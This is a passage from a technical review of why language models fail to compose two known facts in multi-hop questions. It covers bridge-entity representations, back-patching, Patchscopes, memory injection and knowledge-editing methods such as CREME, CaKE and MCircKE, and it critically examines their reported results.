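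To test this, Shi first recorded how the original model represents an entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the state for the bridge phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and only 38% afterwards. Its typical distance from the new country grew slightly, from 0.70 to 0.79 on a relative scale where zero is a perfect match. The fine-tuned model could output the new country's name, but the state that the second hop depends on usually still resembled the old country.

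Shi then replaced only the state for the bridge phrase with the one from the neutral sentence. Across several training methods, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5. Accuracy rose to 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. This is good evidence that the second hop still works after fine-tuning and that the bridge representation causes many of the failures.

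The replacement experiment doesn't show that form alone is the problem, because the inserted state is both in the right form and in an early enough layer. It also doesn't account for every failure, since even with the replacement, Qwen2.5 answers barely more than half of the questions, although it knows most of the second facts. Shi's single-author preprint is also recent, and its results need independent confirmation.

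The explanation seems weaker for facts a model learned in its original training. Shi tested Qwen2.5 on 758 prompts like "The person who wrote [title] died in". Replacing the bridge state at layer 8 raised accuracy from 27% to 39%, a much smaller gain than with fine-tuned facts.

A follow-up experiment provides evidence against the idea that the model's bridge states represent the author in a different but consistent form. Shi used half of the authors to fit a linear map from the bridge states to the model's states for the authors' names. If the two forms differed in a regular way, the map should also have helped on questions about the other half, but accuracy on those questions stayed between 23 and 27%. The relationship might be too complicated for a linear map, or the model may never have identified the author at that position, in which case the first hop failed.

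Shi prefers the first kind of explanation and notes that the author appears among the logit lens's top ten tokens at the bridge position in at most 0.1% of cases. That figure is weak evidence about whether the author is represented there, because the logit lens often misses entities that the model won't name next.

### Another answer has more support

The third explanation applies to failures in which the model does retrieve the target. It assumes that several candidate answers gain support as the prompt passes through the network, and that the model outputs the one with the most support at the end. The model can fail to output the target because another candidate has too much support or because the target has too little.

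Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied the first possibility in LLaMA 2 7B, with prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The correct answer is Leopold, but the model might instead give Maria, Mozart's mother, or Constanze, his wife. To trace support for an answer s, they calculated how much each small component of a layer, with output v, raises the answer's log probability when added to the hidden state h:

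importance(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

They first used this measure on single-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" and found four stages:

1. At "Mozart", MLPs add general information about him.
2. Attention at the same position extracts attributes, including the names of both his parents.
3. At "mother" and the last position, MLPs combine these attributes with the relation.
4. Attention and MLPs at those positions extract the answer that fits, "Maria".

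The first two stages match Geva and colleagues' account of how a model recalls a fact. The last two occur mostly in layers 20 to 31, after the model has enriched the subject in layers 7 to 20.

In a transformer, a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so the state at "mother" in the two-hop prompt is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "'s spouse is". In the upper layers, that state strongly supports "Maria". If the last position draws on it at layer 28, only a few layers remain to get from Maria to her husband. Those layers add some support for "Leopold", but the transferred state adds more for "Maria", so the model outputs the bridge entity.

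Yu and colleagues compared the three candidates on 568 questions in which all the entities are people. The correct answer ranked highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the person who fits only the second relation, like Constanze, in 5.3%. When the correct answer did not rank highest, the bridge entity did almost nine times out of ten. In those cases, the position of the first relation also had a stronger influence on the output, as their account predicts.

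These percentages may not represent two-hop questions in general. Family relations make these mistakes especially easy because every candidate is a person closely connected to the others. They also allow shortcuts, since a model may link Mozart directly to Leopold. The comparison covers only three names, so it doesn't show how often the model would have given some other answer.

The wording probably matters too. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has already processed "spouse" by the time it reaches the first-hop position, so the state there should be less likely to support "John Lennon" as the final answer. Yu and colleagues note that models do better with this wording than with "Mozart's mother's spouse". If competition explains the difference, the possessive wording should increase answers that name the bridge entity more than other errors.

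Other studies have found the same type of error. After fine-tuning, 25 to 56% of the mistakes Shi's models made were answers that named the new bridge entity, such as "Latvia" when the question asked for an official language. But fine-tuning had just trained those models to output "Latvia", so this is weaker evidence about facts learned in ordinary training.

Biran and colleagues' results also suggest that models often retrieve the correct answer but fail to output it. Patchscopes produced the correct answer from the hidden state at the last position in 33% (LLaMA 2 13B) to 65% (Pythia 6.9B) of failed compositions. If the models had retrieved the answer in these cases, a bridge entity that appeared late or in the wrong form could not fully explain the failures. However, Patchscopes may have supplied the answer itself, since a state that represents only Lennon could produce a description that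 mentions his wife.

Liu and colleagues emphasize the second possibility, that the target has too little support. They applied Patchscopes to multi-hop questions that GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own. In the early layers, entities from later in the chain were harder to decode than in questions the models got right, especially at the last position. In the deeper layers, the final answer was often no easier to decode than the bridge entities. Liu and colleagues conclude that either the model recalls too little of the relevant knowledge early on, or attention later fails to extract the answer, or both.

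This finding fits Liu and colleagues' recall-and-extract account, but it partly restates the failure, because we would expect the right answer to be less prominent when a model gives a wrong one. To show that weak early recall causes the failure, researchers would have to strengthen that recall on questions the model failed and see whether it then succeeds. Liu and colleagues' other finding, that the hidden states of correct and failed questions differ more as chains get longer, has the same limitation.

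### Separating the three explanations

A single failure can fit more than one of these explanations. If Lennon appears late, the model may answer "John Lennon" because few layers remain to build support for "Yoko Ono". For this reason, Yu and colleagues say that their results partly agree with those of Biran and colleagues. A late representation may also be in the wrong form, because the upper layers mainly prepare the next word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes another combination, in which the upper layers receive the bridge entity but never learned the second fact in a form they could use.

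The explanations still make different predictions about what should correct a failure. Researchers could take one set of failed compositions and make three separate changes to each run:

| Change | Late resolution | Wrong form | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the model's own state for Lennon to an earlier layer | Should help | Should not help | May help by adding support for Ono |
| Keep the layer the same, but insert a state from text that names Lennon | Should not help | Should help | Should help little |
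| Leave the state for Lennon alone, but reduce support for "John Lennon" at the last position | Should not help | Should not help | Should help |

Biran and colleagues' experiment is a version of the first change. It corrected some failures, which favours late resolution as the explanation, but the extra processing could also have improved the form of the state or strengthened the target.

Shi's work gives partial evidence about the second change. In Llama 3 8B, inserting a state from text that names the bridge entity helped up to about layer 10 but became less effective above that. In the same model, Biran and colleagues first found the bridge entity at layer 8.9 on average in correct answers and layer 11.9 in failed ones. If these measurements are comparable, the bridge entity typically appears early enough when the model succeeds but slightly too late when it fails, and putting it in the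 right form at layer 12 would not be enough.

That comparison is only suggestive, because Shi used an instruction-tuned version of the model and different questions, and the averages don't show how much individual questions vary. LLaMA 2 13B also shows no such delay, so its failures probably have another cause. The third change would test Yu and colleagues' account directly, provided the researchers reduced support for "John Lennon" only after the model had a chance to use him for the second hop. If the model then answered "Yoko Ono", it must already have retrieved her. If it gave an unrelated name, the second hop had probably failed before the candidates began to compete.

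## Repairing answers by moving hidden states between layers

A model that identifies John Lennon but doesn't get from him to Yoko Ono may have the right information in a place where it can't use it. In 2024, two groups tried to correct such failures by moving the model's own hidden states between layers, without retraining the model or giving it the bridge entity. Both corrected many wrong answers, but they tried hundreds of patches on each question and counted a success if any produced the right answer. Their success rates are therefore much higher than a user of either method could expect.

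### Rerouting the first answer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes mainly for decoding, but they also used it as a repair. For the running example, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on "the performer of Imagine" and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after some layer. If the first hop worked, this state represents John Lennon.
2. Run the model on "The spouse of", but replace the hidden state at "of" after some layer with the saved one.
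3. Let the model continue, and check whether "Yoko Ono" appears in the next 20 tokens.

The second run is now close to a run on the single-hop question "The spouse of John Lennon". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the method a chain-of-thought Patchscope because the answer to the first hop becomes the input to the second, as it would if the model wrote that answer down.

They combined facts into 1,104 two-hop questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, could state both facts correctly. Vicuna answered nine of these correctly without help (19.57%) and 23 with the patch (50%). It scored 35.71% when prompted to think step by step.

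The comparison is biased toward the patch. Vicuna has 40 layers, which gives 1,600 combinations of a layer to save from and a layer to insert into, and a question counted as correct if any of them worked. The other two methods had one attempt each, and the chain of thought had to reach the answer within 20 tokens, which is barely enough for one written step. The chain-of-thought score is also impossible for 46 questions, since it falls between 16 right answers (34.78%) and 17 (36.96%). It may come from a smaller set, such as 15 out of 42. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to chain of thought.

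The questions are also very similar. In 33 of the 46, the model has to get from a dish to its country and then to the country's capital, largest city, language or currency. A hidden state for a French dish probably contains a lot of information about France, so inserting it after "The capital of" might produce "Paris" even if the model never identified France as the bridge entity.

The patch worked best when the researchers inserted the state between layers 6 and 16, and the source layer mattered less. They suggest that by later layers, the model has already processed the second relation and can't apply it to a new subject.

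To use this method, the experimenter doesn't need to know that the performer is John Lennon, but does need to know which words describe him and which specify what to find out about him. That is easy for questions built from templates. For a question like "Who was the singer of Imagine married to?", someone would first have to find the two parts and put them in the right order.

### Back-patching

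Biran and colleagues developed a method that keeps the prompt whole. Back-patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at one position after layer s.
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace the state at the same position after an earlier layer t with the saved one.
3. Continue the run from there and let the model generate its answer.

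If s is 12 and t is 5, layers 6 to 12 process the state a second time, which gives the model seven extra layers of computation at that position. If late resolution caused the failure, these layers may now retrieve the facts about Lennon that they missed the first time. At the last position, the saved state may contain information about Lennon that attention brought there, and the lower layers can use it to look up his wife.

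Back-patching requires neither training nor knowledge of the bridge entity. To patch the first-hop position, a researcher has to find the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, but patching the last position requires no knowledge of the question's structure.

Biran and colleagues searched over pairs of source and target layers for failed compositions in six models. The table shows the share of failures for which at least one pair gave the right answer. The number of pairs is calculated from each model's layer count.

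| | Layer pairs | Failed questions | Corrected at first-hop position | Corrected at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

At the first-hop position in LLaMA 2 13B, most successful patches moved a state from a lower layer to an even lower one, and patches into the upper layers never worked. Biran and colleagues conclude that repeating the lower layers makes the model more likely to resolve the first hop. At the last position, most successful patches moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one. The model normally resolves the second hop in the upper layers, so these patches may give it more layers in which to finish and access to facts stored only in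 the lower layers.

All four LLaMA models did better with patches at the last position, which Biran and colleagues take as a sign that failures arise there more often. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference exceeds four percentage points only in LLaMA 3 8B, and both Pythia models show the opposite pattern.

### How much the search could explain

The results are less impressive when you consider the number of attempts. As an illustration, suppose a patch has a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the outcomes for different layer pairs are independent. With the 496 pairs of a 32-layer model, the probability of at least one accidental success is

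1 − (1 − 0.001)^496 ≈ 39%

This is close to the success rate for LLaMA 3 8B at the first-hop position. For the 3,160 pairs of LLaMA 3 70B, the same assumption would give 96%, far above the 57% observed, so that model's average accidental rate must be lower than 0.1%. The true rates are unknown. As with decoding, they depend on how common the answer is and how similar the attempts are.

Successful patches are concentrated in certain layers. This is some evidence against pure luck, but accidental successes would also be concentrated in certain layers, because some patches disturb the model more than others. A patch from an upper layer into a lower one can change the output a great deal, while a patch into one of the top layers at the first-hop position can hardly change it, since little attention remains to carry the change to the last position.

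A patch could also succeed because the model was already close to the right answer. If "Yoko Ono" is a narrow second choice, many kinds of disturbance could move it into first place. The results for the six models fit this possibility well. The models rank in the same order by how many failures back-patching corrected at the first-hop position and by how often Patchscopes found the target at the last position in failed compositions, with LLaMA 2 13B lowest and Pythia 6.9B highest. Back-patching may therefore work mainly where the model has retrieved the answer but doesn't output it. Alternatively, some answers may be easy to produce, which would raise both figures because both count a case as a success if any one of many attempts works.

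Correction rates don't rise with the delay in the bridge entity's appearance, which is the problem back-patching is supposed to fix. LLaMA 3 8B has the longest delay, but back-patching at the first-hop position corrected only 39% of its failures. Pythia 6.9B had the highest correction rate and has no delay. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the delay doesn't seem to be the main reason the method works better in some models than in others.

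Back-patching also kept 100% of the correct answers correct in every model and at both positions, but the scoring method almost guaranteed this result. A question counted as kept if its answer stayed right under at least one patch, and some patches, such as moving a state from layer 31 to layer 30, will often change almost nothing. To find out whether back-patching is safe, researchers would have to fix one pair of layers and count how many correct answers become wrong.

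Biran and colleagues do not report the most useful control, which would be to repeat the search over the same layer pairs using random vectors of the same size or states from unrelated questions. Their appendices only add maps of the successful layers for the other models. If the control vectors corrected 35% of the failures in LLaMA 3 8B, the original 39% would be very little evidence that the content of the later state matters, but it would be strong evidence if they corrected only 5%.

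Liu and colleagues list back-patching among the results that others have taken as evidence for hop-by-hop reasoning. On their recall-and-extract account, however, even genuine corrections could occur because a second pass through the lower layers strengthens the right answer without completing the hops in order.

### Back-patching outside two-hop questions

Later studies of other tasks suggest how much a fixed choice of layers can help. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) tests back-patching in Gemma 2 on questions that require the model to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. Searching for the best layer pair for each question raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Many pairs also improved accuracy when applied to all questions, but only modestly, and none came close to 30 points. Moving states from late layers into the earliest ones regularly made the answers worse.

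The same study also tested a "frozen" version of back-patching, in which the following layers don't process the inserted state further. For most layer pairs, this worked about as well as ordinary back-patching, although further processing helped for patches into layers 2 and 4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the later state available to other positions sooner, rather than from processing it again. The same comparison would be valuable for two-hop questions, because if frozen patches also corrected those answers, the repair would not depend on lower layers looking up a fact about the bridge entity at the patched position.

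*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applies back-patching to the hidden states of images in models that process both images and text. It uses one choice of layers for each combination of model and task, which leaves far less room for accidental successes than a separate search for every question. The study also repeats the best patch up to ten times, sending the states through the same layers each time. In all but one combination of model and task, accuracy fell after the first round and kept falling. The paper suggests that this happens because the states become less and less like anything the layers encountered in training. More computation in the same layers is therefore not enough to improve an answer.

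*Process then Retrieve* (2026) moves image states in the opposite direction, from earlier layers into later ones. In PaliGemma2-10B, this raised the logit, the model's score before conversion to a probability, from 12.84 to about 16.4. Doing the same with text states lowered it to −3.86. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, moving image states to later layers made almost no difference. Image states seem usable early on, and skipping layers can even help. So, at least for images, an improvement after moving a state doesn't by itself show that the model had processed it too late.

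### Choosing the patch in advance

Back-patching isn't a practical repair as long as picking the layers requires knowing the right answer. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that chain of thought would be far more effective if the only goal is better answers. In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) tried to automate back-patching for LLaMA 2 7B. They always moved states from layer 15 to layer 8, and trained a classifier to decide which positions to patch.

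The training data came from 1,024 two-hop questions in the MuSiQue dataset, such as one about the awards won by the author of *Missing Person*. Each example records whether the model gave the right answer after a single position was patched. Of the 24,912 examples, 23% were successes. The classifier, a support vector machine, learned to predict success from the hidden state in layer 15. To answer a question, the method runs the model once, applies the classifier to every position, and runs the model again with all the selected patches.

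| LLaMA 2 7B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Without a patch | 18.45% |
| Auto-Patching | 23.63% |
| Chain of thought | 27.44% |

On 1,024 questions, this would mean about 242 correct answers instead of 189. Unlike the correction rates for back-patching, this accuracy is measured on complete answers, without searching for the best patch for each question. Some of the questions also depend on a fact the model lacks, and no patch of this kind can be expected to correct those.

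The classifier is probably not the reason for the improvement. In the final test, it selected all but one or two positions per question for patching, usually leaving out the start-of-text marker, an unknown symbol or a full stop. Moving nearly all states from layer 15 to layer 8 amounts to running layers 9 to 15 twice on almost the whole prompt. A fixed rule that patches everything except the first token might therefore work just as well. Jan and colleagues say that the classifier did better than random choices, but they give no figures, and choosing positions at random is not the same as applying this fixed rule.

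The classifier was right in 81% of test cases, only slightly better than the 76% it would have scored by always predicting failure. It detected fewer than half of the patches that worked. Each of its training examples involved one patch, but the method applies many at once, and their combined effect can be very different from that of any one patch.

The paper mostly describes moving states from layer 15 down to layer 8, but some passages describe the opposite direction. Jan and colleagues also don't say whether they tested the method on questions kept out of the classifier's training data. If they trained and tested on the same 1,024 questions, the improvement could be smaller on new ones. In smaller experiments with 128 questions, accuracy depended on the choice of layers. When the state always moved down by five layers, the best results came from layers 10 to 12.

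Another way to avoid the search is to build the connection into the model and train it. Back attention does this by letting lower layers use states from higher ones.

### Taking states from a written chain of thought

A state can also come from a run in which the model writes out its reasoning. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on 1,319 mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They let the model solve each problem step by step and saved the hidden states of the tokens it wrote. They then told it to give only the final answer, and replaced the state at the last position of this prompt with a saved state from the same layer. They tried the states of all the written tokens, in about half of the layers.

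| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Written chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The patches could correct answers even when the written reasoning had gone wrong. But the result in the last row again depends on an extensive search, with nearly 2,900 patches per problem for a typical chain of 179 tokens and 16 layers.

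As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 patches that had worked on 100 problems in LLaMA and replaced each saved state with a random vector of the same size. Only 20.7% of these patches still produced the right answer, so the content of the state clearly matters for individual patches. But that is still about 13,500 successes, or an average of 135 per problem. Unless these came from only a few problems, random vectors would also have solved a large share of the problems at least once. The control therefore supports the claim that the states contain useful information, but it also shows why the 99.5% is a poor measure of that information.

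A random vector contains no information about the problem, so it probably works by disrupting the instruction to answer directly. The model can write up to 400 tokens after a patch, and it often uses them to reason. When a patch led LLaMA to write out full reasoning, the answer was right in 62.5% of cases, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only a final answer. The lower figure is close to its accuracy without any patch. Many successful patches seem to restart written reasoning rather than supply a finished solution.

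This would also explain why states from early in the chain work best. When the model had enough room to write, patching from a single relative position and layer in the first quarter of the text solved 80% of the problems, while the best position and layer in any later quarter solved 24% or less. Unlike the 99.5%, the 80% comes from using the same position and layer for every problem, although Mehrafarin and colleagues chose that pair because it worked best on those problems. The 80% is almost as high as the accuracy of ordinary chain of thought, as we would expect if the patch mainly makes the model start reasoning in writing.

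In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, combined many states into a single patch. For each question, they averaged the states that had led to the right answer (c⁺) and those that had not (c⁻), and calculated a direction

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in this direction, without changing its length. Across 25 reasoning tasks, this raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Chain of thought reached 69% for LLaMA and 77% for Qwen. With the rotation, the models wrote about 19 tokens per question, roughly a tenth as many as with chain of thought.

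These figures depend on knowing the right answers, because the researchers use them to sort the states into the two groups. Most of the tasks have a fixed set of answers, such as true or false. If the right answer is "true", the first group contains states that make the model say "true", so rotating towards their average may do little more than make the model say "true" again. Rotating towards the average of the failed states instead lowered LLaMA's accuracy to 9%, as we would expect if that average pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Pushing the model towards a particular answer can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models still wrote out short calculations before answering the mathematics problems.

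The improvement disappeared without the right answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task. If the questions shared a direction, this average would also work as a patch for new questions. With this average, accuracy was 46% for LLaMA and 50% for Qwen, no better than with the unpatched prompt, even though the average included the questions they tested. They also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but this didn't improve accuracy either.

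## Repairing answers by injecting the bridge entity or editing weights

Someone who already knows that John Lennon performed "Imagine" can try to repair the model's answer without searching for a useful hidden state to move. They can add a representation of Lennon while the model processes the question, which changes only that run, or edit the model's weights, which changes every later run. Both methods require more knowledge than back-patching, because someone has to supply the bridge entity or the first fact. Editing weights is also riskier, because it can unintentionally change answers to other questions.

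### Injecting the missing entity

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, suspected that models often fail because their attention layers don't retrieve the bridge entity. In their main example, GPT-2 has to complete "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", where the bridge entity is the Great Barrier Reef and the answer is Australia. Their repair has four steps:

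1. Split the entity's name into tokens.
2. Build a vector B with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 for the tokens in the name and 0 for the rest.
3. Multiply B by the transpose of the output matrix W. This turns the set of tokens into a vector the size of a hidden state.
4. Add this vector, multiplied by a strength τ, to the attention output a(ℓ) of one layer:

a′(ℓ) = a(ℓ) + τ Wᵀ B

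The model then finishes the run as usual. In the reef example, the injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Large (36 layers). They wrote 106 pairs of prompts by hand, in which one prompt names the bridge entity and the other describes it. They generated another 1,000 pairs from templates. One of these prompts is "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is", where the bridge entity is Jaap Speyer and the answer is "Dutch". For each model and dataset, they tried injection strengths from 1 to 15 in every layer and reported the best combination. The gains below are the average relative change per prompt, excluding outliers.

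| | Answer probability, entity named | Answer probability, entity described | Average gain from injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, hand-written | 15.7% | 8.7% | 45% |
| GPT-2 Large, hand-written | 28% | 15.7% | 68% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 0.07% | 0.086% | 424% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 0.23% | 0.20% | 204% |

Every prompt in a dataset uses the same layer and strength, so this search inflates the results much less than a separate search for each question would.

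As a control, the researchers injected common words at the same layer and strength. On the hand-written prompts, this lowered the answer's probability by 4 to 10% on average, depending on the model and the type of word. On the generated prompts, the average effect ranged from −17% to +18%. The benefit therefore depends on which words they inject. But common words are a weak comparison for the name of a person or place. "Jaap Speyer" looks Dutch, so injecting his name could make "Dutch" more likely even if the model recalls nothing about him. Injecting the names of other directors, some of them Dutch, would test this.

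### Why a large gain may not correct the answer

A relative gain measures how much the probability grew, but the model's answer depends on which token has the highest probability. Four of Sakarvadia and colleagues' examples show the difference:

| Injected entity | Expected answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Odin | 0.84% | 3.37% |
| Bill Gates | Seattle | 1.55% | 2.44% |
| Mount Everest | Himalayan | 3.40% | 22.58% |
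| Abraham Lincoln | slavery | 30.46% | 63.09% |

The probability of "Odin" quadruples but stays below 4%, so "Odin" is probably not the model's answer. The probability of "slavery" only doubles but ends above 50%, so "slavery" must rank first.

The 424% gain has the same problem. It would raise the average starting probability from 0.086% to only 0.45%. Naming the person, who is the bridge entity, in these prompts didn't make the answer more likely either. GPT-2 Small still gave "Dutch" and the other expected answers an average probability of 0.07%. Most of these failures therefore come from missing facts, not failed composition, and an injection can't help the model reach a fact it lacks.

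The hand-written prompts are a better test. Naming the bridge entity raises GPT-2 Small's average probability by about 80%, compared with an average gain of 45% from injection. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a ratio of averages and the other an average of ratios. Still, anyone who knows enough to inject "The Great Barrier Reef" could write it in the prompt instead. Sakarvadia and colleagues hope to choose the entities automatically, perhaps with a knowledge base. That system would have to solve the first hop itself, so for now injection is more useful for experiments than for repairing answers.

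### Editing attention with a single example

A weight edit can last beyond the question it was made to fix. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced one such edit, CREME, for OpenAlpaca 3B and LLaMA 2 7B in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*. They started from MQuAKE questions that a model got wrong even though it answered both single hops correctly. Among the 200 examples they reviewed, the most common error was stopping at the bridge entity (36%), and another 12% were shortcuts that led to a wrong answer. For instance, when asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, LLaMA answered "Italy", his own country, instead of England, the home of football.

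To find out where the bridge entity matters, Li and colleagues changed the hidden state at the last position so that the logit lens would give the bridge's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary. Doing this in layers 15 to 20 made the right answer less likely, whereas suppressing random tokens had almost no effect. They set negative effects to zero and rescaled the results for each question, so the experiment shows which layers matter but not how much.

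They then looked for the module to edit by running the failed prompt and the second-hop prompt. In the running example, these would be "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". They replaced one attention or MLP output in the first run with its counterpart from the second, and repeated this across the layers. Replacing the attention output at the last position in layers 18 and 19 raised the probability of the right answer most.

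CREME makes this replacement permanent by editing W_O, the matrix that produces the attention sublayer's output. Let k be the input to this matrix at the last position of the two-hop prompt, and v its output at the last position of the second-hop prompt. The edited matrix has to turn k into v while changing its output for ordinary text as little as possible. The solution is

Ŵ_O = W_O + C⁻¹k Λᵀ, where Λ = (v − W_Oᵀk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

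Li and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate the matrix C, which describes the inputs that W_O typically receives. They averaged k and v over several random preceding texts and edited six consecutive layers.

Whoever makes the repair has to know the bridge entity, because the second-hop prompt names it, but doesn't have to supply the answer. The table shows the results for LLaMA 2 7B and compares them with Li and colleagues' own test of memory injection. The last row shows how much more likely the edited question's answer becomes on unrelated questions, which is an unwanted effect.

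| | Probability before | Gain from memory injection | Gain from CREME |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited question | 3.2% | 221% | 1,700% |
| Paraphrases of it | 2.3% | 30% | 799% |
| Other questions with the same first fact | 13.1% | 32% | 127% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.3% | 2,672% | 86% |

CREME does better on every row, but these are again relative gains. In absolute terms, the edit raised LLaMA's accuracy from 6.3% to only 18.3% on paraphrases, and from 29.9% to 38.3% on other questions with the same first fact.

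Some of the apparent failures may also depend on wording. Li and colleagues selected them using questions, but edited the model using incomplete sentences. With those sentences, LLaMA gave the right answer a higher probability than the original wrong one in 59.5% of cases even before editing. CREME raised this to 87.5%.

A more serious objection is that CREME may teach the model the final answer. The vector v comes from attention at the last position, where Geva and colleagues found that models extract the answer to a single-fact question. It could therefore contain "Yoko Ono" as well as "John Lennon". Memorizing Ono would help the model answer paraphrases of the original question, but not questions about Lennon's birthplace.

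Gains on other questions with the same first fact are therefore better evidence of composition. In one case, Li and colleagues edited LLaMA using a question about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. The model had answered "France", but the creator is the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. After the edit, the model also changed its answer about where the creator died from "Paris" to "Baltimore, Maryland", which it could hardly have derived from a memorized nationality. Across the dataset, however, accuracy on such questions rose by only 8.4 percentage points, so the edit only sometimes restores a bridge entity that the model can use in other questions.

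The test on unrelated questions is also narrow. It checks whether the model wrongly gives the edited answer, but not whether it still answers those questions correctly.

### Training a new fact for use in later reasoning

CREME repairs a connection between facts the model already has, whereas knowledge editing has to add a new fact and change the answers that depend on it. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. The capital of his country should then be London, but a model edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow".

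Yao and colleagues explain such failures by the layers that each method edits. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change early MLPs, so the edit may never take effect if the subject of the new fact is an unnamed bridge entity. WISE adds parameters to a late layer, so if the new fact is the first hop, the model may resolve that hop before it reaches the edit. In line with this, ROME did worse when the researchers edited the second hop, and WISE did worse when they edited the first.

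Yao and colleagues also looked at failures in unedited models, using Patchscopes on Biran and colleagues' questions. In one group of failures, the model could use the second fact in some other question with the same bridge entity. In LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, the bridge was decodable at the last position in 59.8% of these cases, not much below the 67.8% for correct answers. In the other group, the model failed with every source that leads to the bridge, and the bridge was decodable in only 17.7% of cases, first appearing around layer 21. Back-patching tended to work better for the first group. For the second, copying the state from the first-hop position to the last position usually helped more. They conclude that the bridge's signal is too weak in the first group and doesn't reach the last position in the second.

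CaKE tries to prevent both problems through its training text. To teach a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, it combines three kinds of example:

- **Statements:** several paraphrases of the new fact.
- **Indirect references to the person:** three people wear red, blue and green, the person in question wears green, and the model has to name the country of citizenship of "the person in green". This should teach the later layers to retrieve the fact.
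- **Uses of the new country:** a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to say on which page the person's country appears.

The colours and page numbers are arbitrary so that the examples don't give away test answers. Another language model, GLM-4-plus, writes the examples from templates. The researchers then train the edited model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They apply LoRA to every layer.

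On two- to four-hop questions from one version of MQuAKE, LLaMA 3 8B Instruct answered 57.1% correctly after CaKE, 24.6% after LoRA training on the bare facts, and 10% after MEMIT. Qwen2.5 7B reached 63.1% with CaKE and 25.9% with LoRA.

In later tests by Shi, a fine-tuning baseline that included six paraphrases of each new fact reached 71% on two-hop questions with Qwen2.5, compared with 75% for CaKE. The question sets differ, but much of CaKE's original lead may have come from the paraphrases and not from the reasoning examples.

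Many of these questions also don't require the model to use the new fact as a bridge. In 241 of the 300 cases, the answer is the new fact's object, such as "Japan", which the model has just learned to say. When Shi used only questions where the new object is the bridge to a fact the model already knew, CaKE scored 27 to 34%, depending on the model, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

The page examples don't help even though they use Japan as a bridge, possibly because their prompts contain both the word "Japan" and its page number. The model can find the number by matching words in the prompt, without recalling anything about Japan from its weights. Balesni and colleagues found that models combine facts more easily when the prompt supplies them.

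CaKE's measured effect on other knowledge also depends on the test. LLaMA 3's scores on four general benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original. But such benchmarks would hardly detect the loss found in Shi's tests, where edited models kept only 25 to 39% of their correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, about as few as after plain fine-tuning.

### Restricting the edit to a circuit

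Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, choose more carefully which parts of the model to train. With their method, MCircKE, they look for a circuit, a small set of attention and MLP modules and the connections between them that matter for a particular question.

The search compares two prompts. One asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the other asks the same about Lionel Messi. For each connection e, the method estimates how much its value x affects the answer:

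score(e) = (x for Santos − x for Messi) × average gradient

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the connection would affect the output. Zhao and colleagues average it over five steps between the two prompts, because a connection can matter even if its gradient is close to zero at one of them. They keep the highest-scoring connections, 4,000 of them in GPT-2 Large, and apply LoRA only to the weights in this circuit. The standard version trains on the single new fact, without CaKE's reasoning examples.

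| Accuracy on two- to four-hop questions | LoRA in all modules | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24.1% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 9.8% | 56.3% | 59.3% |

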